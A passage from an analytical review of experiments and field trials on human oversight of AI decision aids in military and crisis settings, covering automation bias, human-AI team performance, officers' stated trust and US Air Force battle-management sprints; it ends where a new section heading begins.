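A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree rises when software takes over a later stage of the job or does more within a stage. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by the outcome measured, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that the measure rose consistently with automation, −1 that it fell consistently, and 0 that the two were unrelated.

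| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the system works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people must take over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally meant better results during normal operation and worse results after the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The correlations measure only how consistent the pattern is, so a value of −0.34 could come from small losses or catastrophic ones.

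The evidence on workload and awareness is weaker than the evidence on performance. Reported workload fell with automation in six experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. Situation awareness fell in five, did not change in four and rose in two. Both averages sit close to the usual borderline for statistical significance. It would be too strong to tell a crisis staff that automation will relieve them, or that it will leave them unaware. (Military pilots testing a planning agent in a helicopter simulator did show the expected trade-off, with better performance and lower awareness at a higher level of automation.)

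Performance after a breakdown seemed to fall most steeply where automation moved from analysing information to selecting the action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The proposed explanation is that people who choose an action themselves have to compare the options and work out what each would lead to, and people generally remember what they have produced themselves better than what they have read. If software makes the choice, they skip that work, and when the software fails they have to rebuild their understanding of the situation while acting on it.

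This mechanism is plausible and fits Bainbridge's observation that operators need time to get a feel for a process before they control it. It is a reason to automate the labelling of boats on the frigate more readily than the choice of whether to fire. But little evidence supports the figure of −0.90. Only two of the six experiments measured what happened when people took over after a breakdown, and both came from the same group in Berlin. Some human-factors researchers also doubt that averages from laboratory tasks can predict performance in a complex system, whose parts interact in unplanned ways.

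Even if the boundary is real, automation below it can still add risk. The meta-analysis found no level below which more automation brought benefits without added risk after a failure. It recommended keeping people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions where a breakdown would be serious.

In these experiments, a breakdown meant that the automation stopped and people had to do the task by hand. This could realistically happen in war if an enemy jammed a data link or struck a data centre. A language model's more familiar failure is a fluent but wrong answer, which gives people no sign that they need to take over.

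### A harder test: the better of the two

Most of these studies measure whether people do better with AI help. A harder test is whether the person and the AI together do better than whichever of them is stronger alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) applied this test to more than 100 experimental studies, mostly of AI from before the present generation of language models. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

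Results varied a good deal around these averages. When people were stronger than the AI, the combination did better than people alone, but when the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone. This is probably because people who know a task well can better tell when the AI has made a mistake. Combinations also did worse than the better of the two on decision tasks, such as classifying an image or forecasting demand. They did significantly better on creation tasks, such as writing a text, than on decision tasks, probably because a writer can keep the useful parts of a draft, while an officer deciding whether to fire must choose one option or the other.

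These results have so far held up with newer AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, which produces text or images. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better, people alone or AI alone. Removing outliers reduced this shortfall to 0.20.

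If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.53 would lift an average person above about 70% of people working without AI. This benefit is substantial but may be somewhat overestimated, since smaller experiments tended to report larger gains. The shortfall may also be slightly overestimated, because choosing the better of two scores after an experiment sometimes means choosing the luckier one, which makes the benchmark harder to beat.

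The newer analysis also found that people gained more from AI when the AI was stronger than they were. This is compatible with the earlier finding that pairs lose out when the AI is stronger, because the gain is measured against the person working alone and the loss against the AI working alone. If a person gets 60% of cases right alone, the AI gets 85%, and together they get 75%, the pair scores 15 points higher than the person and 10 points lower than the AI.

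The right comparison for a person working with AI depends on who would otherwise make the decision. If law or policy reserves the decision for a person, the relevant comparison is with that person working without help, and the average result is encouraging. If software could safely do the task alone, such as removing duplicate reports after a flood, human review may make the result worse. For decisions about whether to fire a weapon, it also matters that firing wrongly and failing to fire do unequal harm.

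Experiments that divided a task between people and AI had better results on both comparisons. This fits Cummings and Guerlain's design, in which software found the available missiles and a person picked one. The result is only an association, though. Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of factors they examined, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The same caution applies to their finding that people gained more when the AI gave explanations. That finding contrasts with the hostile-ship experiment, perhaps because explanations are more useful to people who have time to read them.

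### Students, short sessions and older aids

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 automation experiments. The trade-off looked much the same in the three experiments with experts, but three are too few to show that training makes no difference. Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman recruited all 247 participants for *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning* through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The participants checked delivery-truck routes that a simulated bot recommended, a task that imitated a military planning problem. Across the newer experiments on generative AI, such crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, so online studies may understate the benefit to a motivated professional.

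Short sessions may exaggerate the harm from bad advice, because a student who makes two decisions after 90 minutes of training has no time to learn where an aid is weak. But they are also too short to show the complacency that can build over months of good advice or the loss of skill through disuse, so they may miss the harms that worried Bainbridge most.

Low stakes are just as hard to correct for. Circling the wrong item on a printed table endangers nobody. Real danger might make an officer check more carefully, but it might also narrow the officer's attention or encourage reliance on the system's answer because it would be easy to defend afterwards. The experimenters also knew which missile was best, or could calculate the cheapest route. There is no comparable way to check whether another government is bluffing, so these results apply more directly to sorting contacts and allocating resources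 than to judging intentions.

The aids have changed most. The Tomahawk students had shaded circles on paper, while an officer in 2026 can ask a language model why it recommended a missile and give it the intelligence it missed. Even in the generative AI experiments, many of the models tested are older than those now in use, because the 2026 analysis accepts only peer-reviewed papers. Better models should improve routine results and might catch the conflict that the students missed, but they also leave less room for a human check to add accuracy.

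## Experiments on whether people catch the machine's errors

A person who can reject a machine's advice is there mainly to catch its mistakes. To measure how often people do this, researchers plant mistakes in the advice and count how many get through. They distinguish two forms of automation bias, omission errors (missing a problem that the machine did not flag) and commission errors (following its wrong instruction). To catch a wrong instruction, the frigate's captain has to check the one contact singled out on the screen, while catching an omission requires somebody to keep looking at all the contacts shown as harmless.

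### Missed problems in the cockpit

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) counted the errors people made on simulated flights with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The computer was very reliable, but not perfect. According to Aviation Today (2000), 80 student volunteers took part, half of them with the aid. The aided students had the instruments as well as the computer's prompts, but they did worse than the students who had only the instruments, and their response rates were much lower.

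This doesn't prove that such an aid would do harm in service. An experiment needs enough failures to count, and an aid that failed less often might still have improved results overall. But it suggests that people with a reliable monitor do less of the monitoring themselves, so a designer can't assume that they will act as a backup. Better machines may make this worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

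Later experiments suggest that people follow wrong instructions for several reasons. Some never check the other information, some see that it contradicts the instruction but discount it, and others look at it without taking in the contradiction. A rule that makes people check would help with the first problem and perhaps do little for the last. People's memory of what they saw is also unreliable. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly scenarios with automation failures, the pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An officer who says after an incident that the radar picture confirmed the software's label may therefore sincerely believe it, even if it did not.

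### The curve of reliance

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the question using a military task and a far larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten harder rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to look. In each of the harder rounds, they gave an answer, usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right. They also varied whether the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being in testing.

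The researchers expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to overrate it, and people who know a lot to have a better idea of when to doubt it. A little knowledge often brings too much confidence, a pattern that psychologists call the Dunning–Kruger effect. To test this, the researchers combined each person's familiarity with AI, experience of using it and factual knowledge about it into one score. After adjustment for other factors, people with the lowest score switched to the AI's answer 20% of the time. The rate rose with the score to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% for people with the highest score.

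The top end of the curve is based on few people. The average score was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, three-quarters of scores were below about 0.31, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. The rise from 20% to 25% is better supported by the data, but it is small.

The task had two possible answers, so every switch either corrected an error or replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of the switches prompted by AI were corrections for those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. In this group, people with more AI background made better choices about when to switch, which matters more for calibrated reliance than how often they switched.

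People also relied on the AI more when they were less able to check it. They switched answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. Relying on advice when a task is difficult makes sense if the advice is good, but it also means that a tired or overloaded officer is likely to rely on the software most when nobody is in a position to notice that it is wrong.

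### Cadets and civilians

Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect the public to do this task differently from the military personnel who do it for real. In the 2026 study, Kahn and colleagues tested this by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Their main comparison included only AI advice in the five easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer.

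| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch after right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, counting only trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice from the AI. The last row is the fairer measure of risk because it counts only the trials in which the advice was wrong. Its 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap.

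The two groups look the same on algorithm aversion, and the paper concludes that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not make them more willing to accept good advice. The published totals give a reason to doubt this. The paper says it selected trials where the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in 44% of them, would produce about 519 trials with AI advice, and the analysis contains 516. The public's total also matches. An AI that gave one of two answers at random can't have contradicted nearly everybody nearly every time. So the 44.4% and 45.1% figures probably include many people who already agreed with the right advice and had nothing to change.

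If that is correct, the two similar figures are weak evidence about aversion in either group. The finding on automation bias still holds, because a switch to a wrong answer is an error however the trials are counted. The real gap may be larger than the reported one, because only people who start with the right answer can switch away from it, and the cadets, judging by their practice scores, probably started with the right answer more often.

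The reason the cadets did better is less clear. The researchers suggest military education and exposure to AI, but they did not assign anyone to training, and West Point selects its students. The cadets were all at an American academy and mostly men, while the public sample came from nine countries and was mostly women. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, and in between chatbots made AI familiar to many people. The researchers argue that this matters little because recognising a wing shape doesn't depend on knowing about technology, but familiarity with AI could still affect how willing people are to believe it.

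Differences in effort may also explain the gap. The public got 52% right in practice, barely better than chance, with no time limit and three features to compare. Many of them may not have been trying. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, but five practice rounds are only a rough measure of effort. None of those factors predicted errors by itself, including AI background, which shaped the curve in the larger survey.

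The experiment also measured only commission errors. It could not show whether the cadets would have noticed an enemy aircraft that the AI had missed, which is the harder job for a watch officer.

### A clock and more than one adviser

Nobody in these surveys faced a crisis, but one recent experiment did compare crisis and ordinary settings. People gave an answer, received advice from a person or an AI, and answered again, with a time limit only in the crisis version. They responded faster in the crisis version, as expected with a time limit, with no significant difference between human and AI advisers. Response times can't show whether people under pressure follow more wrong advice. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the time limit from that of the crisis story, because the two were always used together.

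Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, used a setting closer to a command post. They put 26 video-game players in charge of a simulated carrier group with five aircraft. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send out in defence, and another recommended how many to send against the enemy carrier. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, and had 30 seconds for each one while the battle continued. They saw the final score only at the end.

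Both advisers had flaws, but the defensive adviser's did more harm. It tended to launch several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, while players scored better if they launched later and a few at a time. The timing of attacks made less difference. Yet after a bad game, players who kept the same defence often delayed their attacks, against the attack adviser's advice (p = 0.002 for the effect of a bad result on attack timing). After heavy losses, players also became more cautious overall, which moved many of them further from the defence that worked best.

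The researchers interpreted this as misplaced blame, because players corrected the decision that was easiest to see instead of the one that had hurt them. The players' moves fit that interpretation, but saving aircraft for later is also a natural reaction to having run out of them. Every player faced the time limit, the delayed score and both advisers, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the problem.

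Still, it points to a problem that single-picture experiments miss. A crisis staff with a classifier, a planning tool and a language model must learn which of them to distrust, but the outcomes they learn from arrive late and have many causes. If the frigate's intercept fails, the crew may blame the helicopter plan when the classifier's label was at fault. A log of each recommendation and what the crew did with it would at least let somebody trace the error afterwards.

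### What officers say they trust

Surveys of officers are easier to run than experiments on their behaviour, but they measure stated opinions. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. These senior officers were mostly aged 36 to 55, and future generals and admirals will come from this group. He used a conjoint experiment, which shows people descriptions with randomly varied features and estimates how much each feature changes their ratings. Each officer read about an AI-enabled technology in a large war against a peer adversary and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. The descriptions varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the resulting casualties, and who regulated it.

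Officers trusted AI more when it was highly precise, left a person some control and served a purpose other than killing. They also gave it higher ratings when it protected civilians and their own troops, contributed to the mission and came under international regulation. With ratings converted to a 0-to-1 scale, average trust was 0.70 at the highest precision and 0.59 at the lowest. One step on the original five-point scale equals 0.25, so even this difference was less than half a step.

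These preferences are sensible, and they are evidence against the idea that officers will defer to any machine. But the descriptions included how many people had died and how much the technology had helped, which nobody knows when the recommendation appears. The technology was also a ground, air or space system, and an officer might judge it differently from software that advises on whether to go to war.

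Stated trust is a poor guide to behaviour. In the West Point study, cadets and civilians had almost the same average trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59), yet civilians followed wrong advice more than twice as often, and a person's trust score did not predict their errors. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, also warned that officers may approve systems they don't trust. They might do so because the alternative looks worse, or because superiors want the system in use.

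*Black Box Warfare* (2026), which falls somewhere between a survey and a test of behaviour, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel made combat decisions with a replica of a real targeting aid. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. In a comment under the post, a reader describes the comparison as one between AI and human analysts. Preferring human analysts is a mistake only if the AI's recommendations are at least as good, and when civilians are at risk, a soldier may reasonably want stronger evidence from a source that can't be questioned face to face.

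Together with the results from the cadets, this is fair evidence that soldiers do not automatically approve whatever a machine proposes. It is weaker evidence about a unit at war, because people who know that researchers are watching may take more care than they would on the fortieth target of a night shift. Kahn and colleagues add that individual caution may not help if an organisation's procedures call for more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants.

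### Comparing designs for the human role

No single experiment has compared all the main ways of arranging the human role. The comparison below therefore draws on studies with different tasks and participants, so the direction of each effect is more reliable than its size.

| Arrangement | Wrong advice or missed problems | Right advice | Tested under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the advice | Probably fewer errors | Probably used less | Timed tasks, but no comparison group |
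| Forced reflection or checking | Fewer errors | Unclear | Largely untested |
| Explanations | Mixed | Less aversion among soldiers | Little |
| Stated confidence | Unclear | More switching among cadets | 7 to 10 seconds per picture |
| System that sometimes abstains | Untested | Self-rated experts use it more | No |
| Training on automation bias | Fewer wrong instructions followed, no fewer omissions | Unclear | Simulated flight |
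| Second person on the same task | No improvement | Unclear | Simulated flight |
| Second person judging independently | Better overall accuracy | Better overall accuracy | No |

In most of these experiments, people make their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice, which makes the effect of judging first hard to assess. Everybody in the aircraft surveys did so, so the surveys can't show how people would have answered if they had seen the advice first. Judging first may be one reason so few people followed the AI into an error. But *Beyond AI advice* showed that people who judge first seldom accept correct advice either. Judging first is easier to justify for a decision to fire than for sorting hundreds of routine contacts, where there isn't time for it anyway.

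The best-supported way to reduce automation bias is to make people engage with the evidence. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs promote critical thinking and independent verification of the machine's output. For instance, an interface could ask the captain to name one piece of evidence against "attack craft" before enabling the fire option. This takes time, and a busy crew may learn to type anything into the box.

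Telling people that they will answer for mistakes seems to do less. In the cockpit experiment by Mosier and colleagues, accountability imposed by the researchers did not significantly change pilots' performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, however, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this link afterwards by comparing pilots, so it may only mean that careful pilots both feel responsible and check more. These results are a reason to write the check into the procedure rather than rely on a warning about blame.

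**Explanations** can increase or decrease reliance on AI. They reduced aversion among the Israeli personnel and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations. They did not improve accuracy in the hostile-ship experiment described earlier. Romeo and Conti's review found that explanations that are too simple or take too much effort to follow can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

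A fluent explanation can also persuade people to choose a worse option. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people chose between two funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of best choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund cut it by almost 30. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when people learned that it came from a bank with an interest in the outcome. Choosing a fund is very different from choosing a target, but the chatbot is more like the tools that staffs now use than a printed label is. An explanation that shows the sensor data and identifies missing reports is safer than one that supplies an argument, because an officer can check that information.

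A registered trial may soon show whether good AI advice makes people less alert to bad advice later. Rønning (2026), in *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*, gave some managers helpful AI advice on two cases, then gave all participants misleading advice on a third, a failing project that had already cost $90 million. Under the heading "Bias risk", the misleading advice warns against stopping the project, although the bias actually lies in continuing it. The trial recruited 102 eligible participants, about half its target, and had posted no results by early November.

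**Stated confidence** helps only if it is accurate and people pay attention to it. Cadets did pay attention, switching answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as "extensively" tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The young civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%. The well-tested adviser was no more likely to be right in the experiment, so the cadets gained nothing by trusting it more, but in service that would usually be the right choice. A description of past testing is also less precise than a score for each recommendation. Parakh and Feigh showed such scores to half of their players, but they pooled the two groups when analysing how players reacted to losses, so we can't tell from that analysis whether the scores helped.

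A system that **abstains** gives no advice in some cases, ideally those where its advice would be poor. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how 455 participants reacted to abstention in a series of financial decisions. Half had an AI that always gave advice, and half had one that abstained on two of the first six decisions. For the last two decisions, both groups gave their own answers before receiving advice.

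Among the 30% who rated their own financial skills highest, acceptance of the final advice was 38.2% with the constant adviser and 53.3% with the selective one. Among everyone else, it was 73.4% with the constant adviser and 68.1% with the selective one, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap among self-rated experts arose mostly because their acceptance fell over time with the constant adviser but held up with the selective one. On questions they had first got wrong, it fell from 57% to 41% with the constant adviser and stayed above 60% with the selective one. The researchers think that experts tire of weighing up one recommendation after another. The experts did report about a fifth less mental effort with the selective adviser, but the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2.3 percentage points of the difference.

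This is promising for a staff officer who has begun to dismiss every alert. But the advice in the experiment was never wrong, so the experiment can't show whether abstention helps people catch errors. In the earlier formula for a human check, abstention may lower *f*, but its effect on *d* is unknown. Greater openness to advice could make people easier to mislead. The system also withheld its advice at random, whereas a real one would leave people with the hardest cases, perhaps in the last minutes before a deadline. On a radar screen, people can also mistake a lack of advice for a lack of threat. A contact that the classifier can't identify therefore needs a visible "unknown" mark, or abstention will produce the omission errors that people are worst at catching.

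**Training** has a similar limitation. In a separate experiment on two-person crews and people working alone, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training focused on automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A plausible reason is that people can learn to question an instruction on the screen but have nothing to question when an alarm fails to sound. Exercises in which the software fails to flag a problem might work better than lectures about bias. Some laboratory evidence supports this, since an aid's failure changes people's later behaviour more than a run of good advice does. But too many planted failures would teach crews to distrust a good system.

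In the same experiment, **crews of two** were as likely as people working alone to miss problems that the automation had not flagged and to follow instructions that other information contradicted. Two people who share a display are hardly independent checks, and each may assume that the other is looking. The separate tiebreaker in *Beyond AI advice* did better.

Neither experiment tested a designated challenger, someone assigned to argue that the software is wrong. The crew result suggests that a challenger would need different information or a different task from everyone else. On the frigate, one officer could work from the raw radar track and the port reports without seeing the classifier's label, then tell the captain what the boat appeared to be. That would take a qualified officer away from other work for several minutes. It could catch both omissions and wrong labels, which neither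 training nor abstention has yet done in these experiments, but nobody has measured whether it works under time pressure.

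## Trials with officers, analysts and emergency dispatchers

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were students or online volunteers doing a simplified task. A few trials have tested software with people doing something close to their own job: air force crews planning operations, soldiers analysing reports and dispatchers answering emergency calls. These trials give a better picture of how a tool fits into real work. But the military ones are small or loosely controlled, and the organisation running a trial often wants the software to succeed.

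### Air battle managers in a hurry

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas under the name DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Programmers from several companies, plus one military team, worked alongside air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle. Each team then had about two weeks to build an AI tool for one part of the managers' job.

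In DASH 1 in April, battle managers had to decide how to respond to something on the battlefield, such as by attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. They worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. According to Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, the average decision time fell to a seventh with the software, which made about as many errors as people did. Because everybody used the software second, practice may explain some of the gain in speed, though hardly all of it.

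DASH 2, held in July, focused on choosing the best weapon for a target. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, from the U.S. Department of War (the new name for the Department of Defense), reports that the AI tools answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams, with comparable accuracy. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

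That is about 300 solutions per problem, far more than anybody could read. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that the tools ranked their options, often with reasons. A battle manager could therefore look at just the top few, so the ranking matters much more than the number of options. Only about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, although the Air Force thought a single fix would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, about 90 options in a list of 300 would not work, and it matters most how many of those are near the top.

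Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who helped lead the project, was more cautious than the official release. He told reporters that the software had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three, but that some of the software's plans would not have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the mistakes were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes one of his examples, in which the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud.

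Claude's account and the official one can both be true, because people make mistakes too. But a plan with the right target, the right aircraft and the wrong sensor looks fine at a glance, and seeing the problem takes some expertise. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, expected later tools to do better, and wanted a person to keep checking the plans for the foreseeable future.

One of the battle managers told DefenseScoop that if he needed to investigate something, he would automatically think of a reconnaissance aircraft, when a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. Software can help by suggesting the satellite. But he also said that he did not have the training to make full use of other services' equipment. The software's unfamiliar suggestions may therefore be the most valuable, even though he is least able to check them.

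### The 97% result

In DASH 3, held in September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain wrote courses of action for problems such as moving aircraft away from a damaged base or protecting a disabled navy ship. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

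Col. John Ohlund, the project's director, listed several caveats, some more important than others, in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*.

The problems were deliberately unfamiliar. Most participants knew air operations, but the scenarios also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The 48% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how well an experienced staff plans in its own field. But crises often present people with unfamiliar problems, and such a tool might be most useful for those.

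The experiment used unclassified substitutes for real data. Participants who knew the true performance of their equipment had to work from about 20 pages of new documents, and under pressure they forgot or misremembered parts of them. The software had the same documents and made no such errors. This difference is partly an artefact of the experiment, but it also reflects a real advantage of computers, since staff in a crisis also have to absorb a lot of new material quickly.

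The winning company's staff had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into something the algorithm could use. This seems the most serious caveat for crisis work. The time of under a minute excludes the hours people spent on this preparation, and in the first hours of a real confrontation the reports will be messy and keep changing.

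Finally, the tools did only one of the thirteen steps that the Air Force's model of planning lists between a problem and an executable plan. Saving 18 minutes on that step matters much less if the other twelve take a day than if they take five minutes. Ohlund also said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

The Air Force's comparison also favoured the tools, because it set the best of several tools against typical human performance. The best human team presumably scored above 48%. The simulation also left out most of the weather, and organisers announced effects such as closed airfields by hand. DASH 3 was therefore a weak test of whether the new tools had stopped making mistakes like the infrared one.

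Even so, these problems are unlikely to explain the whole 49-percentage-point gap. The best tool was probably much better than these crews at this step when the data were clean and the problem was unfamiliar. It is still unclear whether it would beat specialist staff using their own systems.

### Did anyone measure the person and the tool together?

The DASH 3 figures compare people with software. In service, an officer would take the software's plan and change it. One participant, Lt. Ashley Nguyen, described the work the same way, calling some of the plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. But the published results don't include scores for plans that an officer had corrected.

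DASH 1 timed people working with the tools, and the final demonstrations in DASH 2 compared human-only teams with human-machine teams. But the published accuracy figures for both describe the software's answers, so readers can't tell from them whether officers caught the software's mistakes or spoiled some of its good plans.

The earlier formula for a human check gives an idea of what to expect. If a tool is right 97% of the time and rejecting its advice simply reverses the outcome, a reviewer has to be more than 32 times as likely to reject bad advice as good advice. Planning is more forgiving, because an officer who rejects one plan can take the next on the list. Suppose that the next plan is as likely to be viable as the first. With the same symbols as before, accuracy after the check is

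(1 − *e*)(1 + *e*(*d* − *f*)),

so the check helps whenever the officer rejects bad plans more often than good ones. If 70% of a tool's plans are viable, an officer who rejects half of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones would raise that to about 79%.

Giving the officer a list of plans works only if the plans fail for different reasons. A tool that ignores cloud cover may assign the wrong sensor in every plan, so switching to the second one won't help. The officer then has to recognise the shared fault, which is harder than choosing between plans.

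In another Air Force experiment in 2025, people and software both picked out targets. According to Fletcher (2025), in *Air Force experiments with using AI to seek combat targets*, the Air Force called human intuition, experience and situational awareness "complementary" to the software's output and used the more accurate human answers to improve the algorithms. If the two are complementary, they would be worth combining, provided someone can tell which to believe in a given case.

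The 2026 experiments tested tools that do more, but they have not settled this question. In May, an event called MASH chained three tools. The first suggested possible actions against a target, the second matched weapons to those actions, and the third built full plans. One captain said that his team used to need 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking and could now do five or six in that time. Ohlund reported an early trend towards faster decisions, but the analysis was still under way when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* appeared. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that the crews also submitted more and better plans in the second week. By then the developers had improved the tools and the crews had practised for a week, so it is hard to say what caused the improvement.

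Chaining tools also creates more chances for error. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. A person checking between stages could catch some of the errors but would slow the process.

The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026. This time software tracked crews with and without the companies' tools, and specialists analysed their workload, so a proper comparison may now exist. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes the lead researcher's conclusion that a well-designed team can free up an operator's "cognitive resources", but gives no figures for workload or accuracy. Ohlund wants future experiments to use ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which would be more like those in a political crisis but much harder to score.

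### Soldiers analysing a chemical attack

Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, ran a smaller but better controlled trial in Germany. They randomly assigned 30 soldiers from a master's course in intelligence studies to work with or without an AI tool. One dropped out for technical reasons, leaving 14 with the tool and 15 without.

All the participants played an analyst briefing a military leader in April 2017, a few days after sarin gas killed at least 86 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. They had 50 news articles in several languages, including Russian, Arabic and Persian. About a third of the articles were useful, a third mentioned the attack in passing and the rest were irrelevant. The participants had 25 minutes to answer questions and cite sources, then five minutes to rate how likely various claims were and how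 confident they felt.

The tool could answer a question in ordinary language and point to its sources. It also summarised articles and highlighted names, places and dates. The other group had the same screen with a keyword search and the opening words of each paragraph. Seven experienced analysts did the task without the AI or a time limit, and their answers set the standard for marking.

The group with the tool scored 18.2 points on average and the other group 11.5 (p = 0.007). The tool group's probability ratings were also closer to the experts', though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). For example, the experts thought it highly unlikely that the gas was something other than sarin, chlorine or a mixture of the two. Most of those with the tool agreed, while the others rated this as merely unlikely.

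The gain came mostly from questions with short factual answers. The researchers found no significant difference on questions that needed an argument, such as weighing conflicting accounts, but with about 15 people in each group, they could easily have missed a modest one. Still, the pattern fits the software's function of finding and shortening passages. Intelligence staff in a crisis need facts quickly, but a leader's hardest questions usually need an argument.

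Two trick questions showed that the AI search could also be misled by a false premise. When asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the attack, it found a passage that seemed to fit and gave a wrong answer, though no other nation had taken part. It made the same mistake when asked for signs of a conventional explosion without a release of gas. Current language models are probably better at spotting a false premise, but this kind of error is particularly dangerous in a crisis, because frightened staff may ask for signs of an imminent attack and need to be told if there are none.

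The tool made participants more accurate but not more confident. The researchers seem a little disappointed that confidence did not rise, and suggest that both groups felt they lacked time to read everything. The result could equally be good news, since one worry about AI advice is that it creates false confidence. Participants also appear to have judged the tool's functions separately. Three gave up on the name highlighting after it labelled people as places, but the group as a whole rated the summaries highly.

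Both groups answered fewer questions correctly towards the end of the 25 minutes, so part of the benefit probably came from getting through the material faster. The researchers also compare the experts' average time of 3 hours 49 minutes with the participants' 30 minutes as a sign of the time AI can save. That comparison doesn't work, because the experts had no deadline and their answers were the standard that participants mostly fell short of. One of the four researchers worked for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company.

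### An alarm that changed very little

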